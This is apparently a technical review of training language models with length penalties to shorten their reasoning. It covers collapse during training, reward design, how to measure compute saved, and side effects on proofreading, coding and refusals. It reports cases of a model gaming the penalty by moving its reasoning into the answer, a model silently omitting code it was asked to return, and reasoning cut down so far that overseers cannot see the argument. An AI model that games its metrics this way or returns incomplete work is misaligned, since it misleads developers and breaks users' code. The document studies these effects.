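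The other tests showed a similar pattern. On GSM-Hard, a harder version of GSM8K, accuracy fell from 15.3% to 8.1% while the estimated reward rose from −0.33 to −0.12. On MultiArith, an easy set, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.9%. The estimated reward there rose slightly by step 30, but the model then became so brief that the reward fell to 0.75, below its starting value of 0.77.

A simple calculation before the run would have exposed the problem. Xie and colleagues also trained a version of the model to answer without any reasoning, and it got 21.2% on GSM8K. The reasoning therefore added 32.7 percentage points for 78.4 tokens, or about 0.0042 per token with accuracy expressed as a fraction. With any coefficient above that, a model with no chain of thought gets a higher reward than the original, and the coefficient here was 0.005. A developer can run the same check by testing the base model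 with its reasoning switched off. A coefficient below the threshold isn't necessarily safe, because cutting part of the reasoning may still increase the reward.

Xie and colleagues conclude that penalising the length of written reasoning is not enough, and they recommend replacing some of the text with internal states that nobody can read. Their experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. It used one penalty coefficient and a model whose reasoning averaged under 80 tokens, so there was little padding to remove. The length penalty also applied to wrong answers, whereas the penalty in their own method's reward applies only to correct ones.

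### The start of a collapse

Length can fall well before accuracy does. Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with several versions of a length reward. Every version gave correct answers a bonus for being short, and in some, length also affected the reward for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and average tokens for three of the runs. The base model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens.

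| Step | Correct answers only, run 1 | Correct answers only, run 2 | Wrong answers too, weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 76.0%, 1,598 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 |

The second run had lost 21 percentage points of accuracy by step 800, but only one point by step 400. It had also halved its token use by step 400, so most developers would have preferred it to the first run at that stage.

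Accuracy and length at step 400 gave no warning of collapse, since the first run later passed through almost the same values safely. Starting from around 3,000 tokens, the four runs that collapsed lost another 1,100 to 1,500 tokens in the next 200 steps, while the stable run lost about 400. Arora and Zanette suspect that their strongest setting, α = 0.4, lost more accuracy because length fell too quickly for the model to adapt. If length suddenly starts falling faster, that is therefore a reason to save a checkpoint and weaken the penalty, even if accuracy still looks good.

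Lee and colleagues define a collapse as reasoning below a threshold, such as 500 tokens on MATH-500, together with accuracy at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. This definition is reasonable for classifying finished runs but too slow for detecting a collapse during training.

They attribute the collapses mainly to applying the length term to wrong answers, because all three runs that did so collapsed. However, one of the two runs that didn't also collapsed, and five runs are too few to settle the cause. Their explanation also assumes that longer wrong answers get a lower reward, but the formula they print gives them a higher one. The runs do show that limiting the penalty to correct answers does not guarantee stable training, and that one successful run does not prove a setting is safe. Their own method, which weakens the length bonus when accuracy drops, cut tokens on MATH-500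 by 62% at about the base model's accuracy.

Reasoning can also collapse when nothing in the reward favours brevity. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), the reward depended only on the final label, and response length fell sharply after about 70 steps as the model turned to guessing. The researchers then rewarded length, and the model filled its context with repetitive nonsense. They concluded that a reward for length should apply only when the answer is correct. A comparison run without a length penalty helps to identify this kind of collapse, because if that run collapses too, the penalty can't be the cause.

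### Reasoning that moves into the answer

*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (Bondarenko, Hehn et al., 2026) describes work at the chip company Qualcomm on a reasoning model that could run on a phone. In an early version of the training, the penalty counted only the tokens inside the reasoning block. The model soon learned to close the block early and continue its long deliberation in the final answer.

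Logging only reasoning length can make a failed run look like a success. If a model goes from 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 of answer to 300 of reasoning and 2,900 of answer, its reasoning has shrunk by 90% but its compute hasn't changed.

The researchers fixed the problem by counting the total length of the response. Their final reward multiplies correctness by a budget factor. The factor is 1 up to a point somewhat below the budget stated in the prompt, then falls linearly to 0 at the same distance above the budget. After this training, the model's responses were about 2.4 times shorter on average. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95% to 92% in tests that allowed up to 32,000 tokens.

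This reward has no coefficient for the strength of the length pressure. Bondarenko and colleagues found that they could control this pressure through the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which ordinary reinforcement learning also uses. With that penalty ten times weaker, accuracy fell to 90% at the full token allowance but rose from 62% to 72% when they forced an answer after 1,000 tokens. Developers should record its strength along with the length penalty, because changing the drift penalty can also change response length.

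Penalising total length also discourages long answers, which the user may need if they have asked for a program or an explanation. If the answers get shorter along with the reasoning, the developer should check that they still contain what the user asked for.

### What disappears from the text

Compressed reasoning usually contains less backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up of experiments with small open models, cites Arora and Zanette's finding that the average number of backtracks per answer on MATH-500 fell from 19.14 to 6.39. It warns that part of any such fall is automatic, since a shorter text has less room for backtracking.

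Xiang and colleagues counted words and phrases that indicate particular behaviours in DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses, before and after training it with their Adaptive Length Penalty. These counts allow a rough correction for length. The trained model's responses were 49% as long, so a behaviour that kept its share of the text would appear 49% as often. The last column shows how far each behaviour departed from that figure.

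| Behaviour | Count before | Count after | Change per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring alternatives ("what if", "suppose") | 82.9 | 43.2 | +6% |
| Repetition | 269.3 | 125.9 | −5% |
| Planning ("first", "next") | 24.0 | 10.8 | −8% |
| Backtracking ("wait", "actually") | 34.9 | 13.3 | −22% |
| Verification ("check", "confirm") | 7.1 | 2.4 | −31% |

Xiang and colleagues say that training mainly removed repetition and largely preserved planning. After the correction, both shrank in line with the text. Only backtracking and verification became clearly rarer. Keyword counts are crude, but *Side effects of length penalty in RL* also finds that the rate of "wait" per token fell during training. The longest correct rollout for a problem usually had a higher rate of "wait" than the shortest, so rewarding short correct rollouts discouraged its use.

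Shorter reasoning can contain a larger share of checking steps. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) compares a model's reasoning on AIME 2025 before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model took about as many steps but expressed each one more briefly. Verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of steps and backtracking from 5.6% to 6.4%. These figures reflect the whole training, so they don't show what a length penalty would do by itself.

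Losing checks matters if they were catching mistakes. In one of Qualcomm's examples, the original model found the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10 is divided by 9, then confirmed it by several other methods, using 2,822 tokens in total. The trained model calculated it once, using 559 tokens, and the checks it dropped weren't needed. To find out whether training also removed useful checks, a developer can count, before and after training, the responses that first state a wrong answer and then correct it. If these corrections become rarer and first answers are no more accurate, the penalty has removed useful checks.

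Compressed models sometimes stop showing their working. In *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025), the compressed model stopped writing out calculations in its reasoning and gave only high-level directions. Some answers that had been right became wrong and others improved, so average accuracy alone would not show the full change.

Accuracy can rise when most of the reasoning is gone. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) added a length penalty to training on a yes-or-no question about stories. Average length fell from about 115 tokens to 17, and accuracy rose from 88.7% to 91.9%. Seventeen tokens is about a dozen words, which leaves little room for an argument. That may be enough for a user who only wants the answer, but an overseer needs the reasons. Developers should read a sample of responses at each checkpoint, because none of the usual measurements shows whether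 the text still contains an argument.

### Pressure before the model has learned enough

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, so a penalty that shortens them also changes which solutions the model can discover.

Suppose long attempts at a hard problem succeed 5% of the time and short ones 0.5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is 56% if they are long and 8% if they are short. When all 16 fail, there is no correct solution to reinforce, while easy problems continue to push the model towards shorter attempts. Removing the penalty later may not restore performance on hard problems if the model has stopped making long attempts.

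When Yuan and colleagues applied Kimi's length reward from the first step, the rollouts became less diverse as responses collapsed. The reward also penalises long wrong attempts, which adds to the problem because some of them may have been close to a solution.

*Not All Tokens Matter* gives a mathematical argument for delaying the length penalty. With a fixed penalty, the length that maximises reward is shorter than the length that maximises accuracy, so the model cuts its reasoning before it has reached its best performance. Delaying the penalty lets it learn the longer solutions first. This protects exploration but does not remove the trade-off between length and accuracy, because once the penalty starts, any positive penalty weight λ still makes the reward-maximising length shorter than the most accurate one.

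To avoid starting too early, the lazy length penalty applies only once batch accuracy is stable. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes GRPO-λ, which applies a similar condition to each problem.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The causes below are the first to check. Several can occur together, so the developer should go back to the last good checkpoint and change one setting at a time.

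| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | Tokens cost too much relative to a correct answer | Lower the coefficient and give every wrong answer the same reward |
| Shortening suddenly speeds up while accuracy holds | Penalty too strong, or magnified by dividing advantages by their standard deviation | Weaken the penalty or remove the division |
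| Reasoning gets shorter and answers get longer | Reward counts only the reasoning block | Count the total length |
| Accuracy falls on hard problems first | Surplus already gone, or the same penalty for every problem | Stop earlier, or adjust the penalty to difficulty |
| Many responses hit the limit | Limit too low for the model's current length | Raise it, then lower it in stages |
| Entropy falls and hard problems stop producing correct rollouts | Length pressure began too early | Delay the penalty until accuracy is stable |
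| Responses fill up with repetition | Reward for length, or a target that is too long | Remove it, or apply it only to correct answers |

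## Measuring the compute saved at a given level of capability

Length-penalised training usually changes a model's accuracy as well as the length of its reasoning, so a figure such as "37% fewer tokens" does not show how much compute the training saved at a given accuracy. If accuracy fell, the base model might also have reached the lower accuracy with fewer tokens.

### Accuracy plotted against tokens

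A tester can judge a claimed saving by plotting a curve of accuracy against average tokens per response for each model. Each of a model's effort settings gives one point on its curve. If a model has no effort settings, the tester can get points by capping the response length at several values.

On a plot of accuracy against tokens used, the horizontal gap between two models' curves at a given accuracy is the compute saved, in tokens, at that level of capability. The vertical gap shows which model is more accurate with the same number of tokens.

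Arora and Zanette's 2025 results for a 7-billion-parameter model are an early benchmark for this work. They report that training with α = 0.1 cut tokens by 16% and accuracy by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, by 37% and 2.2 points on MATH-500, and by 65% and 1.7 points on GSM8K. They also tested the base model with token caps, counting unfinished responses as wrong, which provides enough data to draw rough curves of accuracy against tokens. The trained models' figures are averages over three runs.

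| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 32,000-token cap | 56.3%, 12,837 tokens | 93.2%, 4,086 | 92.0%, 1,547 |
| Base, 16,000-token cap | 54.3%, 10,467 | 92.6%, 3,818 | 91.9%, 1,545 |
| Base, 8,000-token cap | 39.0%, 6,814 | 88.9%, 3,316 | 92.0%, 1,530 |
| Trained, no penalty (α = 0) | 54.1%, 11,800 | 92.7%, 3,416 | 92.6%, 1,271 |
| Trained, α = 0.1 | 53.0%, 10,802 | 91.0%, 2,568 | 90.3%, 528 |
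| Trained, α = 0.2 | 52.3%, 9,410 | 89.1%, 2,121 | 87.2%, 263 |

On MATH-500, linear interpolation between the two lower caps suggests that the base model would need about 3,600 tokens to score 91.0%. The model trained with α = 0.1 uses 2,568, so the saving at equal accuracy is about 29%, not 37%. On AIME, the same method suggests that the base model would need about 10,200 tokens to score 53.0%, slightly fewer than the trained model uses. A 16,000-token cap, which requires no training, therefore did as well as this penalty on the hardest test. On GSM8K, the caps make almost no difference because few responses are long enough to reach them, while training removed about two-thirds of the text.

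Training shortened the responses even without a penalty (the α = 0 row). Arora and Zanette traced this to their software, which divided each response's contribution to the update by its length. The effect disappeared when they removed the division. Compared with the α = 0 model, the penalty itself cut 8% of tokens on AIME, 25% on MATH-500 and 58% on GSM8K.

Comparing a trained model with a capped one can also overstate the benefit of training. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) applied a 2,048-token cap to a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to shorten its responses, and its average accuracy on four tests fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Models trained to write about 2,048 tokens stayed within 1.4 points of the original's uncapped accuracy, so the training did more than cut the text off. But 93% of the capped responses hit the limit, so most of them probably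 had no answer to grade, and a base model told to answer at the limit would probably have scored higher. The roughly 30-point gap between the trained and capped models is therefore an upper estimate of what the training gained.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a much larger model, with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. Its reinforcement learning used a linear length penalty and an effort setting that controlled each rollout's token budget. The report plots the model's scores on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, against output length at several effort settings. After reinforcement learning, the model scored higher at similar lengths and reached similar scores with fewer tokens.

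Reflection AI compared the trained model with a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. Without a training run that left out the penalty, the penalty's effect on efficiency can't be separated from the effect of learning to program better. Response lengths stayed broadly stable within each phase of training, so the model may have become more efficient mainly by solving more problems with the same amount of text.

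### Tokens per correct answer

Some comparisons replace the curve with one number. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use correct answers per 1,000 tokens. Turned upside down, this is tokens per correct answer:

tokens per correct answer = total tokens on all problems ÷ number of correct answers

The total includes tokens spent on wrong answers, as it should, since someone pays for those as well. Like Qu and colleagues' ratio of quality to compute, however, the number can improve while a model gets worse, for example because it stops solving hard problems. Suppose a test has 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones:

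| | Base model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 76 right, 2,000 tokens each | 76 right, 1,000 tokens each |
| Hard problems | 10 right, 16,000 tokens each | 2 right, 5,000 tokens each |
| Total | 86 right, 480,000 tokens | 78 right, 180,000 tokens |
| Tokens per correct answer | 5,581 | 2,308 |

The compressed model needs 59% fewer tokens per correct answer, but it fails eight of the ten hard problems that the base model could solve. If it skipped the hard problems entirely, it would need only about 1,050 tokens per correct answer.

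In the failed run that Xie and colleagues describe, tokens per correct answer improved even though the model got fewer answers right. The measure fell from 636 to 488 on GSM-Hard, where the model lost almost half of its correct answers, and from 145 to 83 on GSM8K, where it lost a third.

The number of tokens per correct answer is more useful when split into its parts. Kaiser and colleagues separate the share of responses that finish within the token limit, the accuracy of those that finish, and the average length. On CogniLoad, a logic test about people whose circumstances keep changing, two 2025 models had almost the same accuracy, 76% for o4-mini and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but o4-mini used about 8,200 tokens per correct answer and Gemini used about 19,200. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but many of its responses reached the token limit first. A developer who reports these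 three parts for each level of difficulty, before and after training, will quickly see if the model solves fewer hard problems.

*OckBench* (2025) uses a different single score, accuracy minus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the token count. This protects accuracy better than a ratio does, but someone still has to decide how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth, and users will disagree about that.

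### Why hard problems save less

Training with α = 0.2 cut the token use of Arora and Zanette's model by 83% on GSM8K but only 27% on AIME. They suggest this is because the lengths of correct responses to easy problems vary more relative to their average, which gives training more short examples to reinforce. Responses to competition problems also contain less unnecessary text to remove than responses to easy ones. When asked for 1 + 1, their base model wrote over a page, covering apples, the number line and the Peano axioms.

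Wrong answers probably account for some of the difference as well. The model gets no reward for shortening them, and they make up more of the total on hard tests. Suppose that on two tests, correct responses take 8,000 tokens and wrong ones 16,000, and training halves the correct ones but leaves the wrong ones unchanged. The average length then falls by 45% on a test where the model gets 95% right, but by only 17% on one where it gets half right.

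A study from Xiaomi and Peking University fits this explanation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) found that the model's shortest responses got shorter quickly during compression, while its longest responses, often to problems it never solved, stayed near the token limit.

A small percentage of a long response can still be many tokens. With α = 0.1, Arora and Zanette's model saved about 2,000 tokens per AIME problem and 1,000 per GSM8K problem. A company that wants to predict its own saving should therefore measure the total tokens saved on a sample of its users' requests, instead of averaging percentages across benchmarks.

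### Training on maths, testing on everything else

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether learning to be brief in maths also makes a model brief in other subjects. They penalised length only on problems where all eight rollouts were correct. On those problems, rollouts up to the median length earned the full reward of 1, and beyond the median the reward fell linearly to 0 for the longest rollout. If the median is 4,000 tokens and the longest is 10,000, a rollout of 7,000 tokens earns 0.5.

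Researchers trained MiMo-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Xiaomi, on 113,000 maths problems. Only 10% of each batch came from problems the model had mastered, and the rest was ordinary training for correctness. They had the model attempt each AIME problem 32 times. After 170 steps, its responses were 18.8% shorter and its accuracy was 0.3 points lower. The reductions grew to 28.4% and 1.5 points after 260 steps, and to 37.5% and 2.7 points after 385. Half of the reduction in length had therefore come by step 170, before most of the loss in accuracy.

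Li and colleagues then took a checkpoint that had lost 3 points on AIME and tested it on other subjects:

| Test | Subject | Change in accuracy or score (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | −1.7 | −31.7% |
| MATH-500 | Maths | −0.8 | −41.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | −0.4 | −34.8% |
| MMLU-Redux | General knowledge | +1.1 | −33.4% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | +0.9 | −22.8% |
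| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming | +3.7 | −31.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles | −1.3 | −22.1% |

Responses were at least a fifth shorter on every test, so the brevity carried over. This is useful to a developer who has plenty of maths problems with checkable answers but few in other subjects. However, a penalty can also shorten reasoning in subjects where nobody has checked whether the missing text mattered. The accuracy changes are mostly small, but they also reflect hundreds of steps of ordinary training, so they don't isolate the effect of compression.

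The study's summary gives savings of 20% to 40% "with comparable or higher accuracy", but the largest savings and the gains on AIME came from different checkpoints. To recover accuracy, Li and colleagues returned to ordinary training after compression, and most of the length came back. In a 30-billion-parameter model, 15 compression steps shortened responses by 21%, but 145 further steps to recover accuracy reduced the saving to 10%. A second round raised accuracy more than a point above its starting level, but responses were then only 3% shorter. MiMo-7B-RL also gained about a point, and its responses ended up 3% shorter.

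It may be possible to keep more of the saving. When Liu and colleagues trained on a small dataset, length fell by 55% but accuracy dropped on some tasks. Merging selected parameter changes into the original model recovered the accuracy and still reduced length by 47%.

The savings at Xiaomi also depended on stopping the compression in time. In every experiment, when compression went on too long, the model ended up giving wrong answers without reasoning first.

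### Software agents

An agent works in rounds. In each round it reasons, uses a tool such as a program that runs tests, and reads the result. Li and colleagues ran two experiments with MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion are active at a time. They tested it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bugs to fix.

In one experiment, researchers compressed the model for 80 steps on maths, programming and logic problems that involved no tools, then tested it as an agent with its thinking mode off. It took 96 rounds per task instead of 110, a fall of 13%, and fixed 72.3% of the bugs instead of 73.4%.

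In the other, they compressed a thinking agent directly, with 100 steps on programming tasks. The average trajectory, from the start of a task to its end, shrank by 67%, from 105,000 tokens to 34,200, while the share of bugs fixed fell from 72.1% to 70.3%. The agent learned to take 52% fewer rounds, down from 96 to 46, even though the reward penalised only response length and not the number of rounds. Each round also became shorter, from about 1,090 tokens to 740.

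The same agent also wrote less on ordinary questions. On GPQA Diamond, its responses were 44% shorter and accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.5%. On AIME 2025, its responses were 25% shorter and accuracy fell from 86.5% to 85.3%.

These are the largest savings in the study, and they come from a large model doing practical work, so they matter more than another result on AIME. But each comparison has only two points. The published figures don't rule out that the original agent could have fixed 70% of the bugs with far fewer than 105,000 tokens at a lower effort setting or with a limit on rounds. The averages also mix solved and failed tasks, so an agent can lower them by giving up sooner on bugs it can't fix.

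*AttnCompress* (2026), a method for shortening the history that software agents work from, measures compute more completely. It adds up input and output tokens over all rounds, counts rounds separately for solved tasks, and includes the overhead of running the compression method.

Input tokens matter because the model's input at every round includes the agent's whole history. If every round adds the same number of tokens, an agent that adds 1,090 tokens in each of 96 rounds processes about 5 million tokens of its own history in total. One that adds 740 tokens in each of 46 rounds processes about 770,000, which is 85% less. A server that keeps the key-value cache between rounds avoids most of this repeated work, so the actual saving depends on how the agent is run.

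### Models that come out shorter and more accurate

Many papers report a model that writes less and scores higher than before. The shorter reasoning may have improved the score, but several other factors can produce the same result.

A model trained to think for less time may score higher because fewer of its responses hit the token limit. In the Xiaomi study, the model gained 3.7 points on LiveCodeBench because about 18% of the responses had been too long for the limit and now fitted within it. For a user with the same limit that is a real improvement, but it doesn't mean the model reasons better about code. Lowering the limit from 32,000 tokens to 8,000 took Arora and Zanette's base model from 56.3% to 39.0% on AIME, so at the lower limit a model with shorter responses could look better even if it had lost some ability. The remedy is to report how many responses each model failed to finish,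 and to repeat the test with a higher limit.

Extra training on similar problems can also raise accuracy. On MATH-500, Arora and Zanette's 1.5-billion-parameter model with α = 0.05 used 51% fewer tokens than its base model and scored 83.5%, compared with 83.3% for the base model. The copy they trained without a penalty used 42% fewer tokens than the base model and scored 84.0%. Most of the saving therefore came from the software's length bias, and the penalty itself lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, a loss hidden by the comparison with the base model.

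A weak baseline can make an average method look good. This may have happened in the Xiaomi study, where hard truncation, which cuts responses off at a target length, made training unstable and even lengthened the responses. Liu and colleagues got excellent results from truncation after fixing other parts of the algorithm. The two set-ups differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but outperforming a collapsed truncation run doesn't show that a method would outperform truncation at its best.

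Chance can affect AIME scores substantially, because the exam has only 30 problems a year and each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The first version of Arora and Zanette's paper reported 16% fewer tokens on AIME, with the best penalised model scoring 56.0% against the base model's 55.7%, but it relied on single training runs. For the revised version, Arora and Zanette trained three copies at the same penalty strength, and the average score was 51.8%, which is 4.5 points below the base model.

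Shorter reasoning is sometimes better. Feng and colleagues' experiments with abandoned branches show that removing text can prevent errors, and Nohara and colleagues found cases where accuracy peaks at a moderate length. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, the yes-or-no model trained with a length penalty beat a copy that had the same training without the penalty, so extra training can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that the balance would be harder to strike in long-form writing, so the result may be specific to short judgements.

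### What the training uses

Training a model to shorten its reasoning uses compute. The number of responses needed to offset the training compute is that compute divided by the compute saved per response.

Arora and Zanette's run used 25,600 rollouts. If they averaged 4,000 tokens, the run produced about 100 million tokens. Learning from a token takes roughly four times as much compute as generating it, so generating and learning from all of them took about as much compute as generating 500 million tokens. At a saving of 1,500 tokens per response, as on MATH-500, the model would have to produce about 340,000 responses to save as much compute as the run used. Trying four penalty strengths with three runs each raises this to about 4 million. A popular service would produce that many responses quickly, but a research group might never do so.

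Adding the penalty to a training run that would have happened anyway takes almost no extra compute, and may even save some by shortening the rollouts. Reflection AI used 10,500 processors for four weeks, or about 7 million processor-hours, compared with 160 processor-hours for Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model. But Reflection AI's run also taught its model to program, search and use tools, so not all of that compute should be attributed to the length penalty.

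All the compute used by a separate compression stage, including any later training to recover accuracy, should be subtracted from the compute it saves. Li and colleagues' two rounds on the 30-billion-parameter model took 25 compression steps and 425 later steps of training for accuracy. That is far too much training for responses that are only 3% shorter, and the one-point gain in accuracy is a better reason to do it.

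The average token count is also an incomplete measure of inference compute, because attention work grows with the square of the response length. One response of 18,000 tokens and one of 2,000 take about 64% more attention work than two of 10,000, although the average is the same. A penalty that shortens only the responses to easy problems therefore saves less compute than the average suggests. Reporting the spread of lengths, or measuring processor time directly, avoids this error.

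### Parallel agents

Users normally wait longer when a model reasons more, but not necessarily when several agents reason at once. Meta combines its penalty on thinking time with a mode called Contemplating, in which several agents work on a problem in parallel. The company reports that this mode performs better than a single agent with "comparable latency" and scores 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

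If eight agents that think for 5,000 tokens each replace one agent that thinks for 20,000, the user waits about a quarter as long, but the total rises to 40,000 tokens, before counting any text the agents write to combine their answers. Parallel reasoning can be a good use of compute, and a penalty reduces the compute it needs by shortening each agent's thinking. But a shorter wait does not imply less compute, and Meta's announcement does not state how many tokens the agents use in total. A comparison between such a system and a single model should count the tokens of every agent.

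### Token counts of deployed models

Outside testers can count the tokens a commercial model uses, even when the company hides the model's reasoning. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis does this when it runs its Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks. According to monkfrom.earth, a personal blog that relays the figures, Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete the index in spring 2026, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. The blog attributes Muse Spark's low count to thought compression. Newer models have since replaced all three.

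The figures are useful to a customer, but they are weak evidence about the penalty because they compare models from different companies, with different training data, sizes and effort settings. Muse Spark also ranked below GPT-5.4 on the index, so the two were not compared at equal capability. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, and a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. Reflection AI, for instance, says that Beam needs three to four times less inference compute than many similar models, but Beam activates only 23 billion parameters per token, which can save compute without shortening its reasoning.

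A model may use few tokens because the length penalty worked or because it never wrote much in the first place. To distinguish between these explanations, Meta would have to publish the accuracy and token counts of a version of Muse Spark trained in the same way but without the penalty.

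## Checking for changes in behaviour that maths scores miss

A model can keep its maths scores after length-penalised training but behave differently when it proofreads a document, edits code or receives a harmful request. Training on maths doesn't reward a model for returning everything a user asked for or for explaining a refusal, and a maths test doesn't measure either behaviour.

### Why training on maths affects other tasks

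A model trained to be brief on maths also becomes briefer on other subjects, as the Xiaomi experiments showed, and other habits can carry over too. Training reinforces whatever the short correct rollouts have in common, which may include quicker methods and fewer checks. If a quick method fails on a maths problem, the model loses reward and learns to avoid it there, but it gets no such correction on tasks outside the training data.

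In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest two other reasons why refusals may be vulnerable, both conjectures they did not test. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests before they shorten its reasoning, and the later training may partly overwrite what it learned. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The model may also use its reasoning to consider whether a request is harmful, in which case a model that reasons less is more likely to comply.

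### Shortcuts in proofreading and coding

In early 2026, Luc Feron and a co-author trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 2,400 maths problems with Arora and Zanette's length reward. Their main setting was α = 0.4 for 100 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though they sampled only one response per problem at each checkpoint, so they could have missed a loss of a few points.

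They then gave the model a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked how many spelling errors it contained. The original model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The trained model was right 84% of the time. In half of its wrong responses, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and concluded there were no errors.

With 100 attempts per model, a gap of ten points is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is probably real. But every attempt used the same text and misspelling. The baseline was also the model before any reinforcement learning, so the gap may be partly due to the maths training rather than the penalty.

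How the model failed is more informative than the size of the drop. It worked paragraph by paragraph from the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had apparently changed its method as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, which shows that it could still use the careful method but no longer did so by default.

In the coding test, the model had to refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. The model received a class, a unit of code containing several functions, called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any other method that used it, and return the complete code. Feron and the co-author tested their most compressed model, which had trained for another 60 steps at α = 0.6, with 50 attempts per task.

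Accuracy fell sharply on two of the tasks. In both, the model wrote the new function correctly and copied the class up to where the old method had been. It then often stopped, leaving out the remaining methods, which only had to be copied unchanged. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method did need updating, performance recovered fully.

Feron and their co-author consider this mild laziness because the model still made every edit that mattered. That is fair if a programmer pastes in the changes by hand. But if a tool replaces the old file with the response, the missing methods are lost, and any code that relies on them will break.

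The reward is a likely cause, because it counted the tokens in the answer as well as the reasoning, and correct maths answers rarely require the model to copy out long passages.

The researchers had another language model read the chain of thought for signs that methods would be missing, but it could not detect the omission. Comparing the returned file with the original would have immediately shown that methods were missing.

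### Terse refusals and ordinary chat

The same researchers gave three models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception. A language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal. The researchers compared copies trained at α = 0.4 with copies trained without a penalty, which is a better control than the one in the spelling test.

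Terse refusals rose in all three models, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 3 for an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Refusals with an explanation became rarer. The two kinds of compliance changed only slightly, and in no consistent direction. So the penalty mostly removed explanations from refusals, without making these models noticeably more willing to help with fraud. Someone whose legitimate request looks suspicious now gets no hint of how to rephrase it.

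Ordinary conversation showed no marked change. On 100 real user requests, a language model compared the answers of the penalised and unpenalised copies of Qwen3-4B for invented facts, confusion, hostile tone and the wrong amount of information, and found them very similar. A sample of 100 would reveal only large differences, however. If invented facts had risen from 5% of answers to 10%, that would be five more answers, which is within the range of chance. (The researchers also tested faithfulness with hints, and it rose.)

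### Refusal, hallucination and multilingual accuracy

Zeng and colleagues compared six ways of shortening reasoning, each against the model it started from, on four tests:

- **HarmBench** has 400 harmful requests. The score, which they call refusal accuracy, is the share of responses that an automatic judge classes as safe.
- **AgentHarm** has 176 harmful tasks that require several steps and the use of tools. The score is the rate at which the model completes them, so lower is better.
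- **FaithEval** contributes questions that the accompanying text can't answer. The model should recognise this instead of inventing an answer.
- **MMLU-ProX** tests knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages.

Only two of the six methods, Thinkless and L1, use reinforcement learning. Of the other four, BeConcise adds the words "Be concise." to the system prompt, TokenSkip removes tokens from the reasoning, VeriThinker trains a model to verify solutions, and the researchers' own variant trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The Thinkless model's responses were longer than its base model's on all three tests for which the study gives lengths, so shorter responses can't explain its lower scores. That leaves L1, which trains a model to follow a length target in the prompt, as the only reinforcement learning method that could show an effect of shorter responses.

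Aggarwal and Welleck describe training the 1.5-billion-parameter L1 model with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 maths problems, starting from DeepScaleR-1.5B. Zeng and colleagues, however, label all the L1 models as "distillation", which usually means training one model to imitate another. The versions with 7 and 8 billion parameters appeared four months after the 1.5-billion-parameter version. L3 Lab, which released them, lists them without saying how they were trained, and the replication instructions in Aggarwal and Welleck's code repository mention only the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The larger models were probably trained the same way, but their starting models and training data are less certain.

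The 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, allows the widest comparison. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed | Unanswerable questions recognised | Multilingual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.8 | 55.5 | 75.8 | 65.9 |
| L1, exact target | 58.8 | 61.7 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 61.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 |
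| BeConcise | 63.0 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 69.0 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 54.3 | 75.0 | 60.3 |
| Preference training | 65.0 | 55.4 | 75.0 | 65.6 |

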